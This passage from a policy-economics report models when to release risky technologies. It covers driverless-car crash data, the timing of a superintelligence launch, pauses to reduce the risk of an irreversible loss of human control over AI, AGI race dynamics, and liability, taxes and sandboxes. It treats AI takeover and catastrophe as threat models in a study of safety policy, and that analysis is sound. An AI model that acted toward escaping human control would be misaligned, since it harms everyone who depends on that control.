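*Two of RAND's scenarios for the United States (assumed inputs, modelled results).*

Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster when they drive more miles. In these two scenarios, however, holding the cars back delays near-perfection by only five years. Most of the deaths caused by waiting occur because the cars arrive twenty years later, so the case for early release would still hold if driving improved the cars less than assumed.

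The learning in their model also differs from that in Gans's. Driving makes the cars better, but it doesn't reveal whether they are dangerous, because their model takes the cars' safety at release as given. A car known to be 10 percent safer than a human driver brings an expected gain from its first mile, so a planner has no possible harm to learn about by waiting.

Real regulators would not know this. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 63 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent lower death rate at the usual 5 percent significance level. If its death rate were 90 percent lower, fewer than 500 million miles would be enough (own arithmetic). Kalra herself asked how anyone could establish a car's safety before wide use. A strict standard delays release, but regulators can check whether a car meets it much sooner than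 they could with a lenient one.

Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right policy probably lay between the two extremes. Suppose early release risked a backlash that ended the technology before it saved anyone, and late release did not. Waiting would then save more lives on average in the two scenarios above if the chance of a backlash exceeded 47 percent, by this report's calculation. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, and states that neither he nor the company influenced its report.

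### Did the cars improve with use?

Waymo's record offers a test of the assumption about learning. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues, who found that Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes over their first 7.1 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. EVMagz reports the company's figures for June 2025, and Waymo itself published later updates at 170, 220 and 270 million miles.

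| Driverless miles | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with an airbag deployed | Fewer crashes with serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% | – | – |
| 96 million (to June 2025) | – | 79% | 91% |
| 170 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 270 million (to June 2026) | 82% | 82% | 95% |

*Waymo's cars compared with human drivers in the same areas, cumulative totals.*

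Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has barely changed while the total distance driven has grown 38-fold. The reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown, but it depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these than human drivers would have had, which implies that 3 happened and about 58 were expected. One more would have lowered the reduction from 95 to 93 percent (own arithmetic).

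Other data are no clearer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported incidents by the miles that all companies drove autonomously in California from 2020 to 2024. The rate fell over time, but chance could easily explain the trend (p = 0.274). The rate also counts some incidents that happened outside California.

These figures don't prove that the cars stopped improving, because cumulative totals mix old software with new and the human benchmarks differ between studies. Scanlon and colleagues also point out that driverless taxis in San Francisco moved from safer streets to streets with more crashes when they began commercial service. A fleet that keeps the same advantage over human drivers on harder roads may have improved a good deal.

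Still, by this measure Waymo's cars had passed RAND's 75 percent mark after 7.1 million miles, about 1/460,000 of what Americans drive in a year. Most of the improvement must therefore have come before wide use, from development and small-scale testing. That supports limited testing more than it supports releasing a car barely better than a human driver.

The evidence that the cars are now safer is stronger, and some of it comes from outside the company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that crash rates can be compared only for operators that publish their mileage, which in practice has meant Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million Waymo miles, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was an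 exception, with a higher rate than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study that found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. These results apply to the mapped city roads where Waymo operates, as Quartz (2026) notes.

### Growth against extinction

Delay is harder to judge when the technology might make everyone rich or kill everyone. The economist Charles Jones studied this case in 2024. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises his problem as one in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction.

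In its simplest form, another year of AI permanently raises consumption by a fraction g and has a chance δ of ending everything. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of current consumption. The planner should keep the AI running as long as

g/δ > v.

As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and being alive more, so v rises until the planner stops. How soon this happens depends on relative risk aversion. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent, and v starts at 6.

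| Relative risk aversion | Years the planner runs the AI | Total risk of extinction | Growth in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55-fold |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6-fold |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.3-fold |

*Simplest version of the problem, with assumed values (own arithmetic).*

With an annual risk of 2 percent, g/δ would be 5, and the planner would never start.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher incomes do. With risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 14 percent. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life expectancy, the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent, whatever the risk aversion (own calculation, counting only people now alive and not discounting). Bostrom reports that in Jones's work, too, lower mortality greatly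 increases the risk worth accepting.

Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that Jones treats the risks as known. The planner who stops after 40 years stops because people have become rich. Surviving that long has not changed the estimated danger. If δ were uncertain, the planner's estimate of it would fall with each year without a disaster, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and the planner might continue longer.

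### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom, a philosopher, asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if the aim is to benefit those already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful launch would let medicine hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

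(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is also a poor guide to when to launch, because society can wait for the risk to fall. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and s the annual rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Without discounting, expected life is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

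(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

| Rate at which the risk falls | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | None |
| 5% a year | 32% | 8.7 years |
| 10% a year | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 50% a year | 5% | 4.8 years |

*Best launch with Bostrom's life expectancies (own arithmetic).*

Bostrom's more detailed models also favor the longest delays when safety progress is moderate, because waiting is pointless if progress is slow and a long wait is unnecessary if it is fast. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

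In most of these models, the planner knows the risk at every date, and waiting lowers the risk without giving the planner new information about it. Bostrom adds learning only in a later version, where researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. The planner launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, and this policy does better than any launch date fixed in advance.

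### Who counts in the calculation

The most serious objection is that Bostrom leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing, a question he sets aside for later work. If the planner cares only about humanity's survival, m₀ becomes the annual risk of extinction from other causes and m₁ drops out. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety work reduces AI risk by 10 percent a year, the risk at which to launch falls from 19 percent to 1 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, the wait then grows from 9.5 years to 39 (own arithmetic). *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which weighs the same two dangers, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors would accept more.

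People alive today would not agree on a date either. By the same formula, if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years would launch at a risk of 50 percent, while someone who expects to live another 60 years would wait until it fell to 14 percent (own arithmetic). Bostrom accepts that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch. Choosing a date based on an average doesn't justify making the young bear a risk for the benefit of the old.

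A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, but that people will still quote it in favour of speed. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view, which here counts only people now alive, as the whole truth, and that it is worth working out what one part of a moral outlook implies. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, a worry that counts even on the person-affecting view.

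### Using the time to reduce the harm

In Bostrom's models, waiting is useful because people spend the time making the technology safer. This reason to delay would apply even if nobody learned anything about whether the technology was harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo add it to their model by letting a harmful technology become harmless at a rate that may fall as its scale grows. The time might go into safety research, vaccines or new laws. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should start building the capacity to regulate before the risks are clear, because building it takes so long.

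In the running example, let f be the chance that a period of waiting turns a harmful technology into a harmless one, and suppose the planner never finds out whether it was harmful. At p = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.18 + 0.72f, compared with 0.18 + 0.54s for a study with detection chance s. Repairing the technology is worth more than detecting the harm because society can then use it. Waiting is better than a permanent release if f exceeds about 28 percent.

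This assumes that nobody could make the repair after release. If a company could fix the technology just as easily after release, release would be worth 0.38 + 0.72f, and waiting would only lose the first period's gain. The delay is justified only if the chance of repair is at least 28 percentage points higher before release than after (own arithmetic). The case for repairing the technology before release is therefore stronger for published files, which a company can't update once others have copied them.

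### Whether to do safety work now or later

Gan applies this idea to an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. The model covers an 18-month period, from AI that can automate all software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan assumes that, without a pause, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75 percent. He takes this figure and the length of the period from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and stresses that both are judgements, not estimates. In surveys he cites, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent.

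The danger has two sources. Existing models are dangerous for as long as they operate, and each advance to a stronger model adds danger of its own. A pause stops only the second, so its value per month is

mA − w.

Here A is the total danger still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly danger from the models already running. At the start, the assumed values give 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, in units where 1.386 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. This result falls over time and becomes negative just before month 16, when the current model is very dangerous and little danger is still to come. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause at any time only adds risk.

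In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability to safety research, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. But Gan had to assume how productive safety research would be. He chose a value at which a simpler 12-month pause lowers the risk to 40 percent, which is what the AI Futures Project judged strict regulation could achieve. If safety research were half as productive and the risk without a pause were still 75 percent, the first pause would leave a risk of about 37 percent (own arithmetic).

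Developing further before pausing might make safety research more productive, because researchers would have stronger models to study and to help them. Gan finds that a later pause is better only if

extra protection after the later date > protection lost before it + added danger during the pause.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of the period | Knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
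|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

*Effect of a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario (assumed parameters).*

In this scenario, Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause late therefore holds only if research tools improve and early findings lose much of their value as models advance. Even then, the gain is only three percentage points. Nobody has measured how well safety research on one generation of models carries over to the next.

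A late pause may also begin after the risk has exceeded a legal limit. Gan considers a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk and also to delay no advance by more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. At the assumed productivity of safety research, meeting the cap would take at least 17 months even if all computing power went to that research. If productivity were below 57 percent of the assumed value, no policy could keep both promises. A policy that starts with a year of pure safety research can keep both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. At 69 percent, this policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

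Some of the safety gain requires no delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a case in which the company shifts computing power from serving customers to safety and keeps developing models at full speed. This lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for someone who starts with a lower estimate. These results depend on the same kind of assumed productivity.

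### Waiting for a better product

Firms also delay adopting AI because next year's models will be better, a reason unrelated to harm. Tewari (2026), who works at a venture capital firm, models this choice in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. The firm in the model can install a system now, wait, or run a pilot to learn how to use the technology. An installed system captures only part of later improvements, because upgrading it means rebuilding software and retraining staff.

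Suppose a system costs 1.2 to install and earns 1 per period with today's model. Once installed, it captures a fifth of any later improvement. Next period's model is equally likely to earn 1 or 3. A pilot costs 0.25 and raises later earnings by a fifth. The second column of results shows what happens if the firm expects next period's model to earn 2 or 4 instead.

| | Future model earns 1 or 3 | Future model earns 2 or 4 |
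|---|---|---|
| Install now | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Wait | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Run a pilot, then decide | 0.83 | 1.91 |

*Tewari's model with assumed values and a discount factor of 0.9 (own arithmetic).*

When AI is expected to improve more, it is worth more to the firm, but the firm waits longer to install it. Installing at once would again be best if an installed system gained more than about two thirds of later improvements. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster progress can slow adoption, but in their model this happens because a sector that could not stop using the technology would suffer more damage.

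Tewari's firm ignores harm to others, so its delay is not a substitute for precaution. It will install the better model as soon as that is profitable, even if the model is also more dangerous. The firm learns from its pilot how to prepare data and train staff, but may learn nothing about harm to outsiders.

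## Firms' incentives and the choice between taxes, liability and approval

In most of the models so far, a planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses decides when to release a technology. In practice a firm usually decides. It may bear only part of the harm, think harm less likely than other people do, or fear that a rival will move first. Governments can make firms pay for harm after it happens, tax the risk in advance, or require approval. Which works best depends mainly on why the firm's choice differs from the planner's.

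### Why a firm releases too readily

In the running example, a planner who will learn nothing more releases the technology if p is below 0.25. Suppose a firm collects the whole benefit b but bears only a share w of the damage d, and its estimate of the probability of harm is a times society's. It releases the technology if

p < b / (w × a × d).

If a firm bears only half of the damage, or thinks harm is half as likely as society does, the threshold rises to 0.5. If both are true, the firm releases the technology no matter how likely society thinks harm is (own arithmetic).

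Guerreiro and colleagues analyze how a developer behaves when it can test a system before release. People will pay less for a system they expect to harm them, so the developer has a financial reason to consider harm to its users. It has no such reason to consider harm to everyone else. If users overlook the harm to themselves, as they might with a manipulative system, the price doesn't fall and the developer ignores that harm too.

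The developer therefore releases some systems that the planner would test first, tests others on more people than the planner would, and, after testing, keeps some on the market that the planner would withdraw. Optimism affects the size of the test by lowering the loss the developer expects during it and raising the probability the developer assigns to a good result.

The next table applies their test-size formula to the running example, again assuming that 20 percent of possible use is certain to reveal the harm.

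| Probability of harm p | Planner | Firm that bears half of the damage | Firm that bears all of it but thinks it half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20% | Releases to everyone | Releases to everyone |
| 0.60 | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0.8% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.15% | 1.6% | 20% |

*Share of possible use in the first period (own arithmetic, with α = 0.5 and κ = 0.2).*

At p = 0.8, the planner's small test is worth 0.02 to society. The 11 percent test loses 0.11, and the optimist's 20 percent test loses 0.26.

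Acemoglu and Lensman find a similar gap in the speed of adoption. In their illustration, a firm bears the square root of the damage D that its sector does, so a firm in a sector with D = 4 bears 2. With growth of 2.6 percent under the new technology, firms in 92 percent of sectors would be using it by year 30, while the planner would allow it in 29 percent. With growth of 3.8 percent, the figures are 37 and 14 percent (own arithmetic).

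Firms may also adopt a new technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. These platforms could be among the first to adopt the technology when they should be among the last.

### Why firms may test too little

Older models imply the opposite about testing. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) studied players who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one of unknown value, and see one another's results. Each would like the others to try the risky option, so they try it less than would be best for the group. But a player may also experiment more today because good results would encourage the others to continue, producing more information for everyone.

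*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies a version in which a single success proves that the risky option is good. Players again experiment too little. They give up when a lone player would, even though the group would gain from continuing.

In the running example at p = 0.3, a conclusive test allows later use worth 0.63. Suppose two firms would share this equally, and either can run the test at its own expense. If the test costs 0.4, it is worth running for the two firms together, but neither will pay 0.4 to gain 0.315. If it costs 0.2, each firm would run it if the other didn't, but would rather the other ran it. If they decide independently and follow the same strategy, each tests with a probability of about 37 percent in equilibrium, which leaves a 40 percent chance that neither does (own arithmetic).

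In these models, the player who experiments bears the loss from a test and everyone learns from the result. The model of Guerreiro and colleagues instead has a single developer, who passes much of the loss on to the public and has no rivals to learn from the test. A government that makes firms pay for harm during tests may therefore keep them from taking too much risk at the public's expense, but worsen free riding. How much it worsens free riding depends on how much a firm can learn about its own product from another firm's results, which may not be much for AI models that differ in training and safeguards.

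### Making firms pay for harm

Guerreiro and colleagues find that if firms must pay for all the external harm they cause, and agree with society about its probability, they make the same choices as the planner about testing, release and withdrawal. In the running example, a firm that must pay 4 per unit of use if the technology is harmful expects to gain 1 − 4p, the same as society. The regulator doesn't need to estimate p, because the firm does.

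This no longer works if firms are too optimistic about the risk. The last column of the test-size table describes a firm that will pay for all the damage but thinks harm is half as likely as society does. At p = 0.3, this firm skips the test. A firm that thinks harm is impossible expects to pay nothing, however strict the liability law is.

Liability also fails if firms cannot pay for the harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer that can lose no more than its revenue. If revenue is 1 per unit of use in the running example, the expected payment is at most p, so the firm always expects to gain 1 − p from release. At p = 0.9, it expects to gain 0.1 per unit by releasing a technology that causes society an expected net loss of 2.6. If the firm also had other assets worth 1 per unit of use, it would release up to p = 0.5. Its choice matches society's only if it can pay for the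 full harm of 4 (own arithmetic).

Victims may also struggle to prove how much harm they suffered and which developer caused it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad and Thomas Ulen's 1983 work on this problem. Even a solvent firm pays for only half of the damage if that is all courts award.

Compulsory insurance could help with both optimism and insolvency. An insurer who shares the regulator's estimate would charge 4p per unit in advance, whatever the developer believes. But Guerreiro and colleagues also report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, and if no insurer will offer cover, requiring insurance amounts to a ban.

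Liability can also deter firms too much. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, studied an activity that a firm can investigate before introducing it and that people continue to learn about afterwards. They compared approval beforehand, compulsory withdrawal after bad news, and liability. They recommend ruling out liability and relying on approval or withdrawal when the activity brings large benefits to others, because liability discourages firms from introducing it. When those benefits are small, liability is useful because it discourages excessive experimentation.

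In the running example, a firm that collects only half of the benefit but pays for all of the damage releases the technology only if p is below 0.125. If p is between 0.125 and 0.25, liability would block a release that society should want (own arithmetic).

### Taxing the risk in advance

A regulator could instead tax firms for the expected harm before anyone knows whether the harm will occur. In the running example, the tax is 4p per unit of use. It is based on the regulator's own estimate, so optimistic and pessimistic firms pay the same rate. Because firms pay up front, they cannot avoid the tax by going bankrupt later. If the firm suffers none of the harm itself, this tax is enough to correct a single decision about release.

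A tax on test users is not enough to correct a firm's decision about testing, because the firm's estimate of p also determines how much it expects to gain from the results. When p = 0.8, a firm that estimates p at 0.4 thinks a good result is three times as likely as the regulator does. Even after paying the tax on every test user, it tests on 7.5 percent of possible use instead of 0.8 percent (own arithmetic).

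Guerreiro and colleagues derive a further tax that corrects this difference. To set it, the regulator would have to know each firm's estimate. Asking firms for their estimates would not help, because optimistic firms would pay more tax and would therefore claim to be pessimistic.

A regulator who cannot see these estimates must charge every firm the same rate per test user. Suppose the regulator estimates p at 0.8, half of all firms agree, and the other half put it at 0.4. A tax equal to the expected harm is then worse than a ban, because the optimistic firms test too much and society loses 0.018 on average. The best uniform rate adds a surcharge of 3.3 per test user to this tax. It reduces the optimists' tests to 1.2 percent of possible use, which is still too much, and the other firms' tests to 0.13 percent, which is too little. Society then gains about 0.015, compared with 0.018 if every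 firm ran the planner's test (own arithmetic).

Acemoglu and Lensman's regulator has a different problem, because harm varies from sector to sector. The ideal tax on a sector that uses the new technology is

pλη × (D − γ)Q_N / (ρ − g_N),

where γ is the damage that the firm itself would bear, in the same units as D. The tax is the annual chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by the present value of the damage that the firm would leave to others.

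In a sector with D = 4 and γ = 2, new growth is 2.6 percent in year 30. Relative to the old technology's output that year, the firm gains 0.20 from the new technology and expects to lose 0.18, so it adopts. The tax of 0.23 makes it wait (own arithmetic).

The tax rises as the technology improves, because more damage is at stake, and falls with each year that passes without a disaster. It eventually reaches zero if λ, the rate at which people learn about the danger, exceeds g_N, the rate at which the technology improves, as it does in the published example. If g_N is higher, the tax never disappears.

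Governments may find it hard to set a separate tax for every sector. A uniform tax can delay adoption, but the firms that expect to bear the least damage will still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a uniform tax can reproduce the adoption path a social planner would choose only if the sectors that do more damage to society also do more damage to their own firms. In the opposite case, where the sectors most harmful to society do the least damage to their own firms, they find that under the best uniform tax no sector adopts until a certain date, when all adopt at once.

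### Keeping the most harmful sectors out until a date

A regulator can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology by barring only those above a chosen level of damage from using it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this rule a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no testing. They prove that when firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some restriction of this kind is better than leaving firms alone.

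The best date to lift the restriction balances lifting it too early, which allows the technology into sectors where the expected damage still exceeds the gain, against lifting it too late, which keeps it out of sectors where the gain has become greater.

In the published example with new growth of 2.6 percent, firms in the more harmful half of sectors (D above 3) would all adopt between about years 27 and 31. The planner would admit these sectors one by one between years 35 and 43. If the regulator must choose one date for all, the best is about year 40, which is up to five years too late for some sectors and about three years too early for others (own arithmetic).

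The regulator needs to know roughly in which sectors the technology could do the most damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this requirement reasonable and compare their rule with the European Union's proposed AI Act, which put stricter duties on uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. They add that regulators should revise such rules as AI improves and people learn more about its risks.

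### A limit on the test, followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues' main result is that a regulator who cannot observe firms' beliefs can still achieve the planner's outcome with two decisions. The regulator first either allows a full release or limits the number of test users, and after the test either approves full release or orders withdrawal.

The limit works because every firm in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and bears less of the harm than society does. Each therefore wants to test on at least as many people as the planner would. If the regulator sets the limit at the planner's number, all firms choose that number, whatever they believe. In the example with two kinds of firm, society gains the full 0.018. The limit also works when firms could not pay for the harm they might cause.

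A tax could achieve the same result if it took all of a firm's revenue whenever the firm's number of users differed from the number the planner chose. Approval therefore has an advantage over taxes with a constant rate per user, but not over every possible tax.

However, a limit cannot make a reluctant firm test. A firm that is more pessimistic than the regulator, or that hopes to learn from a rival's trial, may test on fewer people than the regulator wants, or on nobody. The regulator would then have to subsidize testing or require it by law.

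The result also depends on whose estimate of harm is used to measure welfare. Guerreiro and colleagues use the planner's estimate, which the regulator shares. A policy that carries out the regulator's plan will look ideal by that measure, even if the firm's estimate is better.

Suppose the regulator puts p at 0.3, the firm puts it at 0.15, and use is reversible. The regulator requires a test limited to 20 percent of possible use. If the regulator is right, the test is worth 0.16 more than an immediate full release. If the firm is right, the test is worth 0.32 less, because society gives up most of a period's expected gain. Someone unsure whom to believe should support the test only if the regulator is more than twice as likely as the firm to be right (own arithmetic).

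Guerreiro and colleagues treat the disagreement as honest and lasting. They accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and courts can enforce payment. The case for approval is therefore strongest when developers are overconfident and weakest when their confidence is based on evidence the regulator lacks.

Even a regulator with a good estimate must judge how much a test will reveal and act properly on the result. Guerreiro and colleagues call regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape policy to suit themselves, a significant risk, but leave it out of their model. Let z be the chance that a captured regulator approves the technology after the test has revealed harm. At p = 0.3, the value of the 20 percent test then falls from 0.59 to 0.59 − 0.81z. An overcautious regulator who refuses approval after a clean test with probability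 z lowers the value to 0.59 − 0.63z (own arithmetic).

### Why Gans prefers taxes and liability to bans

Gans takes a more favourable view of taxes in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, which models two competing technologies. If everyone has the same estimate of harm, a tax equal to the expected harm leads firms to choose the right technology. Under a further assumption about how research effort produces advances, scientists also work on the right one.

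He then assumes that governments can act only against a technology that has already proved harmful, and that nobody can pay more than the technology earns. Under these assumptions, a ban on research is the worst policy, because firms keep using the existing harmful version. A ban on use is better, a tax is at least as good as that ban, and liability is at least as good as the tax.

Suppose technology A has reached a quality of 2 but causes damage of 1.5. Technology B has a quality of 1 and a 30 percent chance of causing the same damage. Sectors range from those perfectly suited to A to those perfectly suited to B.

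| Policy | Share of sectors using A | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using A | 0% | 0.275 |
| Tax on A's proven harm | 33% | 0.383 |
| Liability, with limited ability to pay | 42% | 0.392 |
| Planner's choice | 48% | 0.394 |

*Gans's model with assumed values, after research has finished (own arithmetic).*

The tax drives too many sectors from A to B because nobody pays for B's possible harm. Liability makes B's users consider that harm too, but they still expect to pay less than its full cost.

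Gans disagrees with Guerreiro and colleagues less than he appears to. In his model, firms share the regulator's estimate of the harm, so their optimism cannot weaken the effect of liability. He also concentrates on technologies that, once they are good enough, are worth using despite their harm. He accepts that very large harms strengthen the case for bans, and says it is relatively optimistic to assume that governments can impose liability at all.

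### How rivals reduce the value of waiting

Even a firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes may refuse to wait if a rival could take its market. In the running example at p = 0.2, a perfect study is worth waiting for if release is permanent. But if the firm earns nothing once a rival has moved first, waiting is the worse choice when the chance of a rival moving first is above 47 percent (own arithmetic).

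The problem is more severe if a rival's mistake would harm everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the second player receives a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player C. The payoffs are

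deploy first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)C − I

let the rival deploy first: SπV − (1 − π)C.

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player wants to go first once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large C is.

If I = 1, π = 0.8 and S = 0, the players race as soon as the prize V exceeds 1.25. But deployment has a positive expected value for the first player only if the prize exceeds 6.25 when C is 20, or 11.25 when C is 40. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and this higher threshold the "suicide region". With V = 3 and C = 20, going first has an expected value of −2.6 and letting the rival go first has an expected value of −4, so both players race even though they expect a loss (own arithmetic).

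This result requires each player to be certain that the rival will deploy if they don't. Let h be the chance of that, and suppose nothing happens if both hold back. Going first is then better only if

πV − I > (1 − h)(1 − π)C.

With V = 3 and C = 20, a player races only if h is above 65 percent. With C = 40, h must be above 82.5 percent (own arithmetic). A larger catastrophe thus deters players again as soon as there is some chance that the rival will hold back. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players decide before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Agreements and inspections that make a rival's restraint believable may therefore discourage racing more than further warnings about the danger.

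Tan also predicts that disasters short of extinction will not slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. That seems too strong, since the 2026 incidents with AI agents led OpenAI to pause training for a time.

A player who believes its own system is safer than the rival's has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. With C = 20, a player who puts its own chance of success at 82 percent and the rival's at 80 percent needs a prize of only 0.73, instead of 1.25, to race. At 85 percent, it will race even without a prize (own arithmetic). Greater concern about catastrophe then speeds up the race. The reasoning is sound for a player whose system really is safer, but both players may believe theirs is, and at least one must be wrong.

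Tan proposes sharing the prize and making the first player liable. In the example with C = 20, the second player would have to receive about 44 percent of the prize to close the gap between the two thresholds (own arithmetic). The liable player would pay 2C, the total cost to both players. Tan concedes that nobody could collect this payment after an existential disaster, but argues that it would still deter developers because they cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be existential or smaller. This is only partly convincing, because a developer that expects to pay nothing in the worst cases will take only the smaller failures into account. Guerreiro and colleagues find the same weakness in limited liability.

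Lian and Schaab (2026), in *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition*, study how competition between countries affects their incentives to regulate. If half of a technology's damage falls abroad and all of its benefit stays at home, a national regulator in the running example would allow release up to p = 0.5, twice the threshold for the world as a whole (own arithmetic). Approval by a capable national regulator would then be best for that country, but not for everyone else.

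### Sandboxes in law and in practice

Guerreiro and colleagues see Europe as moving towards their kind of regulation, with trials before wide release and bans on some uses, while the United States relies more on liability after harm occurs. They also cite American and German programmes that test driverless cars in controlled environments.

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI systems for a limited time under an agreed plan. The supervising authority can stop a test if it finds serious risks that cannot be reduced. Companies remain liable for harm to others, but they are not fined under the Act if they follow the plan and the official guidance in good faith.

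Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The tests may normally last up to six months and can be extended once for the same length of time. Participants must generally give consent and can leave at any time. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions, which addresses the problem of irreversible tests.

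These rules are weaker than the policy in the model. Companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, and they can sell a high-risk system without a trial there if it meets the Act's other requirements. Consent protects the people who take part, but not outsiders who might be harmed. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, companies have less reason to seek a regulator's help in meeting those duties.

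The best-known evidence on sandboxes comes from British finance. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) compared firms that entered the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox at different times. After entry, firms raised about 15 percent more capital and were about 50 percent more likely to raise any.

This suggests that investors value admission, perhaps because it reassures them about the firm or reduces doubt about how the regulator will treat it. But funding doesn't measure how much harm the trials revealed. A sandbox that approved every product could attract as much investment as one that caught the dangerous ones. To judge how well a sandbox protects the public, researchers would need to know how many products firms changed or withdrew because of trial results, and how often products that passed later caused harm compared with similar products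 that never went through a trial.
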